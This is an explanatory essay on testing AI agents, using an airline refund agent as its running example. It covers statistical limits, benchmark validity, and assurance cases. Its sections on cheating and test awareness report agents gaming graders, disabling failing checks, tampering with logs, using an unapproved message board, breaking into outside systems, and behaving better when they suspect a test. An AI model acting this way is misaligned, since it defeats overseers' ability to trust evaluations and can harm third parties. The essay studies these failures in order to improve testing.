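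IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a band of failure rates, with separate bands for systems that act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and for those that act more often or continuously. At the highest level, SIL 4, the strict end of the second band is one failure per billion hours, a figure people sometimes equate with the whole level. The table adds how much failure-free testing the rule of three requires for the lenient end of each band.

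| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

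Engineers reach the higher levels by combining testing with the development practices that the standard prescribes for each level. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and called it astonishing that users of the standard still didn't agree on what following those practices shows about the reliability a system achieves.

### Why testing runs out

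Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail on only one 10-hour flight in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

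The two NASA researchers also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to remove faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In data on a real program, each successive fault was rarer than the one before, and finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach the target would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write versions of a program and decide the output by vote. This works only if the versions fail independently, but an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

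Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of getting through a further period t after a clean period t₀ is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean requests, the airline would therefore have an even chance that the next 1,000 would also be clean. It handles that many in less than two days. To be 95% sure of a year without a serious wrong refund, it would need 3.8 million clean requests.

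Refund agents are easier to test than flight controls because the airline can simulate requests faster than customers send them, an exception Butler and Finelli allow for. At 10,000 simulated requests a day, 300,000 would take a month, whereas testing a claim of one failure in a billion would take about 800 years. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests practical, but warned that people would then have doubts about the simulation and about whatever decides if a run has failed. If the judge model can't recognise one type of wrong refund, more runs won't reveal it. Each new version of the model also needs new tests, since even a fix can make a program worse by an unknown amount, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993.

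### Prior evidence

An assessor usually has some opinion before testing begins. Bayesian analysis combines that opinion, called the prior, with the test results. A conservative version requires only one modest belief from the assessor and makes the most pessimistic assumptions about everything else.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a safeguard never allows a certain harm, and wants 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the assessor's belief falls on a rate just above 1 in 100,000, which is the hardest unacceptable rate to detect. After n clean runs:

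confidence = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.00001)^n)

This reaches 95% after about 75,000 runs instead of 300,000. With a prior confidence of 50%, it takes about 294,000 runs, and with 95% it takes none, because the assessor already has the required confidence. Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior, which needs its own evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes with no failures. Little such evidence exists for agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* finds no field repository that records both agents' failures and how much the agents were used. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for multi-step agent tasks hold only under assumptions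 that audits don't test.

Confidence that a system is perfect is more reasonable for a short piece of ordinary code, such as a rule that blocks any refund above the ticket price, but it is hard to justify for a language model whose output varies from run to run.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A pass or fail result doesn't show how likely the agent was to fail. An agent may pass one test on each of two requests, even if it would fail the first in 1 run in 100 and the second in 1 run in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a small test.

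One forecasting method starts by estimating, for each query, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. It then takes the ten highest probabilities and transforms them to a scale on which, in theory, the highest values rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending this line gives a forecast of the highest probability among, for example, 90,000 queries from a test of 900. Running each query repeatedly adds little to an estimate of the average, but it is one way to get the probabilities this method needs.

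Researchers tried to forecast whether Claude models from 2024 would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes in their main misuse experiment, their method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

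A factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look for failures, but it is too coarse for the airline, whose estimate and limit differ by only 10,000 euros. Most of the forecasts were also for the probability of one specific text, which researchers can calculate directly from the model. An agent may look up a booking, read an attachment and talk to the customer before it pays, so the airline would have to estimate each probability from many complete runs. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and their test queries came from the same source as the queries they forecast.

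### Limits on what the agent may do

The airline can also change the system so that a weaker claim is enough. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. They cite UK nuclear industry guidelines that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

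If the refund agent pays without a check, the airline needs about 6,000 error-free runs to show an error rate of at most 0.05%. A 100-euro cap on each refund raises the acceptable rate to 0.25%, so 1,200 runs are enough. The airline then depends on the cap, but it can test a fixed rule in the payment system much more thoroughly than it can test an agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* advises keeping irreversible actions behind such controls until the controls have proved reliable in the field.

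### Attackers who adapt

Every estimate so far assumes that future requests resemble a random sample of the test requests, but a fraudster looks for requests that make the agent fail. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the agent pay a refund it shouldn't. Ordinary customers would use it by chance about twice a year, and a test with 300,000 clean runs would have supported a failure rate of almost exactly one in 100,000. A fraudster who finds the wording can use it in every request, which raises the failure rate for those requests to 100%.

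More runs would make the estimate for ordinary customers more precise, but they wouldn't show how long a fraudster would need to find the wording. Jones and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their forecasts because these attackers change their queries in response to what the model does. A confidence interval around an attack success rate likewise covers only the attacks in the test.

Limits on the agent still help. For example, a daily ceiling on total payments would limit the loss no matter what wording the fraudster found or how many requests followed. But the airline would have no sound way to calculate how often payments would reach that ceiling.

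## Why can a good score fail to show that an agent is safe?

Suppose the airline pays for 28,000 test runs and gets the narrow confidence interval it wanted. The interval estimates how often the agent fails in that test. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, or the agent acts differently with real customers, extra runs make the estimate more precise but leave it just as misleading.

### Measuring the wrong thing

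To give a test construct validity, its designers have to define the property they want to measure, find tasks that reveal it and decide how to score the results. They can make mistakes at each step. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined the property they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

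More than a quarter of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed took at least some tasks from whatever data was easy to get. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, if an airline tested an agent with requests from its staff training manual, a good score wouldn't predict how well the agent handles unclear cases, because the manual teaches the fare rules with clear ones.

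Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability, where 100% means the same order. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. It was −67% for a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the more capable models tended to do worse. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

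The predictability score that Rabanser and colleagues use can rise just because an agent solves more tasks. It is based on the Brier score, which had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models answering multiple-choice questions, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20%.

Ren and colleagues want benchmark designers to publish how closely scores correlate with capability. That would help buyers, but the researchers themselves say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A high correlation isn't always a fault either. An airline's agent that reads fare rules better will make fewer wrong refunds, which lowers the airline's risk. But a score that correlates strongly with capability shouldn't be treated as evidence about behaviour that capability doesn't improve, such as whether the agent gives in to a customer who insists.

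A benchmark also may not measure what its label suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two tests of bias should rank the models similarly, but for benchmarks of bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between tests with the same label were often weak and sometimes negative. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

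A concept like bias may have several parts that vary separately, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that all these benchmarks are poor. They also tested only single exchanges, and agents might show a different pattern. Still, a buyer can't rely on the word "refusal" in a results table without looking at the tasks used to measure it.

For agents, the most common wrong target is probably the final result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. GPT-5 read each transcript and looked for broken policies, invented facts, false claims about completed actions, ignored preferences and unanswered questions. The researchers call a success with any such violation "corrupt". On the airline tasks, they found:

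| Model | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking by ordinary success rate, but below it when corrupt successes, which are runs counted as successes despite violations, were excluded. The violations would matter to an airline. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer had confirmed it but never carried it out, and Mistral-Large-3 got refund amounts wrong.

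Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This check provides little evidence about violations the judge missed, and the judge, GPT-5, assessed its own runs as well as other models' runs. The method also requires a written policy, and it gives the same weight to a misquoted rule as to a payment to the wrong person.

*MANTRA* (2026) describes a system that generates compliance tests from procedure manuals and validates the tests with a solver, a program that checks logical conditions. Six models each attempted 285 tasks five times, and none reached very high compliance. Such tests can show, for example, that an agent changed a booking too early, but they can't cover unwritten rules that experienced staff follow.

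### Harms that nobody tests

A test can measure its target well and still leave out the harm that matters. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps using the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The code names capabilities and tendencies that could make a general-purpose model dangerous on a large scale. The researchers used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capability or tendency each one tested.

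More than 100,000 questions tested the tendency to make things up, and about 56,000 tested bias. Only 31 were about offensive hacking, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five about autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

Even the categories with many questions contain fewer relevant ones than the totals suggest. Most of the questions used to test whether a model makes things up come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the classification largely treats a wrong factual answer as a fabrication. The 813 questions on misalignment mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, and a model can know these theories without acting on them.

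Prandi and colleagues show that a company can't cover the code's list by citing popular benchmarks. Their study doesn't show that developers never test for the missing dangers, because it examined only six benchmarks, all made up of questions and answers, and left out coding benchmarks. Agent tests such as AgentHarm and Anthropic's sandbox scenarios cover some of the gaps. Counting questions is also a crude measure of coverage, because one staged task in which an agent could get round a restriction may reveal more than a thousand exam questions.

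The airline could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If none of its 1,000 test requests comes from someone asking about another passenger's booking, a result of zero data disclosures is almost no evidence that the agent protects passengers' data. Khan and colleagues' proposal to give each harm in the risk register its own test would expose this gap, but it wouldn't help with a harm that is missing from the register.

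### Faulty tasks and faulty grading

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two conditions an agent benchmark must meet. Task validity means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grade correctly reflects whether the agent succeeded. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity.

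τ-bench shows how this happens. About 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the grader passes the agent if the database stays as it was. An agent that returns only empty replies therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks. A real agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. For a few other tasks, the grader searches the agent's reply for certain text, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass those too. An airline would call that a data breach.

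Faults in a benchmark can also make an agent look worse than it is. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke when the websites they relied on changed, and this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

Both kinds of error matter for the reliability scores of the 15 models, so Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 of 50 airline tasks that had wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. All the agents were considerably more accurate on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set. Predictability and safety also improved for almost all of them, but consistency and robustness showed no reliable change.

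Calibration improved most clearly because errors in the answer key lower an agent's measured accuracy without changing its reported confidence. Suppose an agent solves every task and always reports 95% confidence, so its confidence is five points too low. If the answer key is wrong for a fifth of the tasks, its measured accuracy falls to 80%, and a tester would conclude that its confidence is 15 points too high. The success rates that Cao and colleagues report probably include such errors, because their case counts are consistent with using all 50 tasks.

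Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for finding these faults and applied it to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database log but didn't check whether it had run. Fixing this and other problems removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

Removing bad tasks shrinks the test, and even a perfect record on 26 tasks can't rule out a 10% failure rate. Designers also miss flaws. In late 2025, CAISI found that agents could still exploit loopholes in its own, partly private version of CVE-Bench, and the benchmark's developers issued an update to close such loopholes.

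### Cheating and contamination

CAISI found those loopholes by having a language model search its records of agent runs for cheating. CAISI calls it solution contamination when the agent gets information during the test that it wouldn't have in real work, such as a published answer. The other form of cheating is grader gaming, in which the agent earns the point without doing the task.

The search found that GPT-5 had solved three tasks on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, using answers or walkthroughs from the internet, and that o3 had solved one this way. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old faults in real software, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the repair. In five of 498 tasks, o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the fault, in one case by switching off the check that was failing.

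These successful cases would move a score by about one percentage point on SWE-bench Verified and by rather more on a test with 40 tasks. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, but none succeeded. CAISI's staff confirmed the successful cases by hand, but CAISI warns that its search may have missed others.

An agent's training data can also contain the test answers. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen even when developers act in good faith, because public test questions spread across the web. Secret or newly written tasks help until they too end up in training data.

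Cheating on a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, because a high score there is a warning. A high score in handling refunds is reassuring, so cheating on that test can make an agent look safer than it is. For example, if an airline's test software kept the correct refund amounts in a file that the agent could open, the agent could score well by copying them, but it would have no answers to copy when real customers asked for refunds. Cheating on the test is also behaviour that the airline wouldn't want in its payment system.

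In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheated solutions and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

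OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. METR later found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hiding the answers protects against theft, but testers also have to protect the scoring code and logs from agents that look for the grader to learn what earns a point.

Testers can cut off internet access, but some tasks need it. CAISI allowed it on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software. Testers can also search the transcripts, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI-based search at first missed one of the four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones to find out what drove the behaviour. This would improve future tests but would not correct scores that companies have already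 published.

### Models that suspect a test

An agent can follow every rule of a test and still give a misleading result if it behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose the airline's agent suspects a test in 80% of staged requests, perhaps because the names and sums look invented, and never breaks a rule in those. In the other 20% it skips the identity check 5% of the time. The airline measures a rate of 1%:

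0.80 × 0% + 0.20 × 5% = 1%

With real customers, whom the agent takes to be real, the rate is 5%.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that this suspicion influenced a choice the model made. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of the same model considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment test. The institute's figure is higher partly because it includes cases where considering this may not have affected what the model did.

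Good results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Sandbox violations fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, but part of that fall could be because the newer model suspects a test more often, and we can't tell from the rates alone how much.

cheema's proposal is that Anthropic should measure the effect of awareness as well as its frequency. The airline could try this by writing two versions of each test request, one copied closely from a real customer's message and one that is obviously artificial. If the agent skips the identity check more often in the realistic version, the gap gives a rough idea of how much suspicion flatters the score. The absence of a gap is harder to read. Suspicion may make no difference, or the agent may have seen through both versions.

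A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic concluded that the Claude models behind the four break-ins had discounted evidence that the systems were real and not part of the simulation their testers had described. A model has less reason to hold back in a hacking exercise if it believes the target is simulated, because breaking in is the task and would harm nobody.

When an agent suspects it is being tested, its measured rate of bad behaviour can go down or up depending on what the test asks for, so testers can't correct for this with a single adjustment. The airline should also check how its agent treats real requests that look like tests, because a payment to a real customer with an odd name still costs the airline money.

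### A different system in use

Even if the airline's test has none of the faults above, its results may lack external validity, because the agent in the test may differ from the one that customers meet. Each part of the system can differ:

| Part | In the test | In use | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The version from March | An update from June | Could mislead either way |
| Scaffold | The developer's instructions | The airline's instructions | Could mislead either way |
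| Tools | A copy of the booking system | The live system and email | Misses data sent to the wrong person |
| Permissions | Payments up to 100 euros | Payments up to 500 euros | Understates the cost of an error |
| Safeguards | Off | A second model checks payments | Overstates the errors that get through |

Developers sometimes deliberately test a system that differs from the one they release. Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that come with its released models, because the aim is to learn what the model can do. The results probably overstate how often a customer's agent would attack anyone, but they may be a fair guide to what happens if the safeguards fail.

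Tests often use simulated customers. In the τ-bench runs that Cao and colleagues examined, GPT-4.1 played the passenger. It sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of those runs counted as successes by accident, although a real passenger would have noticed that no refund arrived.

Testing the exact system to be deployed removes many of these differences, but only until something changes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time and building benchmarks in which testers can rename data fields, reorder responses and introduce faults, so that the tests change roughly as real systems do.

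The closer a test is to the live system, the more damage an agent can do by failing it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the first three break-ins to test environments run by outside companies, from which the models had reached the internet.

The airline can get some realism without that danger by giving the agent copies of real requests while staff make the actual decisions. The agent moves no money, and the airline can compare the agent's decisions with the staff's. But passengers never see the agent's replies, so this trial can't show how the agent handles a passenger who argues.

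### Pressure on the metric

A metric can lose its value once people are rewarded for improving it. Ren and colleagues refer to this as Goodhart's law. It can happen without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues describe how developers keep the techniques that raise the score on a popular benchmark and drop the others, until their methods fit the benchmark better than they fit the work it was meant to represent.

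Choosing the best-scoring version of an agent can by itself make the agent look much safer than it is. Suppose a vendor makes 20 versions of a refund agent, all with a true rate of serious wrong refunds of 0.4%, and tests each on 1,000 requests. Any one version has about a 9% chance of making no more than one such error, but there is about an 85% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. The vendor picks that version and honestly reports a measured error rate of 0.1% or less, although it is no better than the other 19. Retesting the chosen version on new requests would expose this, provided the vendor doesn't choose again whenever the retest result is poor.

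Pressure to improve a score can also change the agent. If the airline pays its vendor more for fewer wrong refunds, the vendor can reduce them by making the agent pass more requests to staff. Wrong refunds might fall by three quarters while staff go back to doing most of the work.

Publishing a second metric that gets worse under such a strategy makes the strategy visible. Refusal and over-refusal can be paired this way, since Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. For the refund agent, the second metric could be the share of requests it settles without help.

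Pairs of metrics still leave other shortcuts open. Secret test questions also become less useful with repeated use, because each time a developer learns its score and adjusts the agent, a little information about the hidden questions ends up in the agent. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that a developer could raise its reliability scores under their own framework without fixing the underlying failures.

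### What flawed tests can still show

Someone at the airline might reply that every test has faults, and that a company that accepted only perfect tests would learn nothing about its agent. This is a good reply, especially when the test result is bad.

Suppose vendors offer the airline 200 agents, half of them unsafe. The airline's test fails 60 of the 100 unsafe agents and five of the 100 safe ones. Of the 65 agents that fail, 60 are unsafe, so failing raises the chance that an agent is unsafe from 50% to 92%. Of the 135 that pass, 40 are unsafe, so passing lowers that chance only to 30%.

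Most of the problems described above make a test miss unsafe agents, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety but a failure is still fairly informative. An agent that pays a fraudster in a simple test can clearly make that mistake, even if the test left out a lot. The main exception is faulty grading. If wrong answer keys made the test fail 50 of the 100 safe agents, only 55% of the failing agents would be unsafe, and a bad score would be almost as uninformative as a good one. The airline should therefore read the transcripts of failed runs before it rejects an agent. There are usually few enough of them to make this manageable.

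Flawed tests are also useful for comparing versions of one agent. A wrong answer key affects both versions, so it is unlikely to explain a rise from two serious wrong refunds in 1,000 runs to 15. An improvement deserves more suspicion, because the new version may be better at recognising the test or finding its loopholes. The airline could reasonably block an update because of a bad result alone. Rabanser and colleagues regard good results on their metrics as necessary but not sufficient for deployment, and warn that companies that forget this may release agents too early.

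## What argument turns test results into a safety claim?

The airline now has several test results and knows some of their faults. To convince its board or an insurer that the agent is safe enough, it has to show how the results support that conclusion and where the conclusion depends on something nobody has tested. It can do this in a document called an assurance case.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the international standard for assurance cases. Its 2011 edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), lists their parts as a top-level claim about a property of a system, an argument for the claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions that underlie the argument. The argument usually breaks the claim into sub-claims until each is small enough for evidence to support it directly. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, also treats context (the scope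 and assumptions that limit a claim) as a separate part. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim we are examining.

Engineers usually use the term "safety case" for an argument that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal use of the method to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries have since adopted it, including healthcare and high-rise building. By the usual definition, a safety case covers one application in one operating environment, so "the agent is safe" is too vague to be its claim.

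An argument can follow the standard and still be weak. The 2011 edition requires the parts to be present and structured in a certain way, but ISO/IEC states in the scope that the standard places no requirements on the quality of their contents.

Scorecards, certificates and risk registers are more familiar than assurance cases and do part of the same job, and an assurance case can use all three as evidence. A scorecard lists results and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. A certificate gives a conclusion, usually without the reasoning, so its holder can't tell which later changes would undermine that conclusion. A risk register lists what could go wrong and the safeguard against each harm, but contains no argument that the safeguards are sufficient.

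### A case for the refund agent

The airline might make this claim:

*In the 12 months from 1 January, version 3.2 of the refund agent will handle English-language requests on the airline's website, with permission to pay up to 500 euros per request. At most 0.05% of requests will lead to a serious wrong refund that gets past the check.*

That rate keeps the loss within management's limit of 50,000 euros a year. The claim doesn't cover version 3.3, requests by phone or the disclosure of passengers' data, each of which needs its own argument.

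The agent meets the limit if it makes a serious wrong refund in at most 0.25% of requests and the check stops at least 80% of those refunds. To claim this for the year ahead, the airline also has to argue that the test requests resemble real ones and that it will retest the agent after any change.

Suppose the airline tests the agent and the check together on 28,000 different requests. The agent attempts 56 serious wrong refunds, and the check stops 51 of them.

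| Sub-claim | Metric | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble those that customers will send | None | The airline drew them from last year's requests, and staff found them typical |
| The agent makes a serious wrong refund in at most 0.25% of requests | Wrong refunds ÷ runs | 56 of 28,000, or 0.2%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 0.25% |
| The check stops at least 80% of them | Wrong refunds stopped ÷ wrong refunds | 51 of 56, or 91%. With 95% confidence, the true share is at least 82% |
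| The airline retests after every change | Changes retested before release ÷ changes in the log | 12 of 12 during the pilot |

No metric shows that the test requests resemble real ones. The airline can compare the share of group bookings or angry messages in the two sets, but requests differ in many other ways, and it doesn't know which differences affect the agent. It has to rely on how it collected the requests and on its staff's judgement. It needs that judgement to apply either percentage from the test to real requests.

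The airline should also record the assumption that no fraudster has found a wording that makes the agent pay every time. The 28,000 runs can't support that assumption, so the airline has to rely on a daily payment ceiling if it is false.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) propose a way to express confidence in the whole case. They treat the steps inside the argument as logic and assign probabilities only to what the evidence shows. An assessor can then combine these into a probability for the top-level claim. In the worst case the doubts add up, so a 5% doubt about each of the airline's four sub-claims could reduce confidence in the top-level claim to 80%. The airline can calculate the doubt about the error rate but would have to guess the doubt about whether the test requests are realistic, so the combined figure would look more exact than it is.

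### Two doubts

In March, the supplier of the refund tool changes the "amount" field from the total for the booking to the amount per passenger. If the agent enters 150 euros for a family of three, the tool now pays 450.

The airline collected all its evidence about the error rate and the check while the old tool was in place. Its claim could still be true if the agent reads the new instructions correctly, but the evidence no longer supports the claim. The airline's rule on retesting should cover this case. At 10,000 simulated requests a day, a new test takes three days, and staff can approve every payment until it is finished.

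But if the supplier didn't announce the change, the airline won't have logged it, and the retesting metric will still be 100% because it counts only the changes the airline knows about. The airline could find unannounced changes by sending the same few test refunds through the tool every morning and comparing the results.

The judge may also miss errors. Suppose an AI model checked the 28,000 runs for wrong refunds and misread the same ambiguous fare rules as the agent. If it found 56 wrong refunds but missed 40% of the total, there were about 93, and the true rate in the test was 0.33%, which is too high.

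The error also affects the sub-claim about the check if the check is built on the same model as the judge. If the check passes all 37 of the overlooked refunds, it stops only 51 of 93 wrong refunds, or 55%. The other 42 get through, which is 0.15% of requests, or three times the limit, and would cost the airline up to 150,000 euros a year. Both sub-claims depend on the judge, even though their evidence appears to be separate.

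Rereading a sample of runs that the judge passed is unlikely to reveal the wrong refunds it overlooked, because 1,000 such runs would contain only about one. Staff can test the judge more efficiently by giving it 200 runs in which they have planted wrong refunds. A judge that overlooks 40% of wrong refunds would miss about 80 of these, provided the planted errors include the kind it misreads.

### Indicators that can prove the argument wrong

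After release, the airline can watch for signs that a sub-claim is false. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires this kind of monitoring through safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) says these indicators are meant to detect in service when a safeguard planned at the design stage isn't working. The standard also prescribes the topics a safety case must address, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*.

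A safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that if the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The airline's monthly total of refunds isn't a safety performance indicator, because no value of it would show that any part of the safety argument was wrong.

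UL 4600 doesn't apply to refund agents, but the airline can use the same idea. The airline already monitors how many wrong refunds the check stops, and that number can serve as the indicator for the error rate. It should be about 30 a month. Suppose the airline sets the threshold at 55. Even if the check stopped every error, an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.25% would exceed the threshold in only about one month in 50, so exceeding it is good evidence that the true rate is above 0.25%.

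The threshold is much worse at catching small breaches of the claim. If the check still stops 91% of wrong refunds, an agent with an error rate of 0.4% would exceed the threshold in about three months out of four. At 0.3%, which also breaks the claim, it would do so in only one month in 14. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but cause more false alarms. With counts like these, exceeding the threshold is strong evidence against a sub-claim but not quite proof, and a month without exceeding it is only weak evidence that the sub-claim holds.

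The airline can also have an indicator for the sub-claim that had no metric, that the test resembles the real work. Staff could record the share of real requests that fit none of the test's categories. A share above 2%, for example, would show that the test no longer resembles the work, though a lower share wouldn't prove that it does.

### How a developer argues from its tests

AI developers now publish arguments of this kind about much larger harms. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four of them. In one, a model could automate research and development so well that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or gives an AI system with dangerous goals the means to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's main claim is that this risk is "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and for its weaker models.

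The argument has two steps. Anthropic first claims that Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in any key field, using AI research as an early indicator for the others. It then claims that this is enough to consider the risk low. Its evidence is mostly about the first step:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
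| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum score on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, according to Anthropic |
| Pace of improvement between models | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

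The second set of research tasks was meant to rule out a dangerous level of ability, but Opus 4.6 scored slightly above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the test as evidence that the model lacks this ability, though the score doesn't show that the model has it. The threshold was based on the judgement of the person who designed the tasks. The model also scored close to the maximum on the first set, so the argument rested mainly on the survey.

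In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assesses this part of Anthropic's argument claim by claim. METR agrees that the risk was very low but finds that the evidence in Anthropic's report doesn't establish this.

Most of the criticism concerns the survey. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "less than 50%", so 16 such answers would be consistent with a true probability of either 1% or 40%. Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the others, and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds. One of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. Staff also learned from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to decide whether the model had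 reached a higher risk level.

METR also found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. The harm it describes also doesn't require full automation, since progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. A better survey would not have fixed these gaps, because the evidence was about the wrong claim.

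METR expected Anthropic's limited reply to correct the account of the survey, and removed its objection to that account from an updated version of its review. Its objections to the survey's design and to the reasoning remained.

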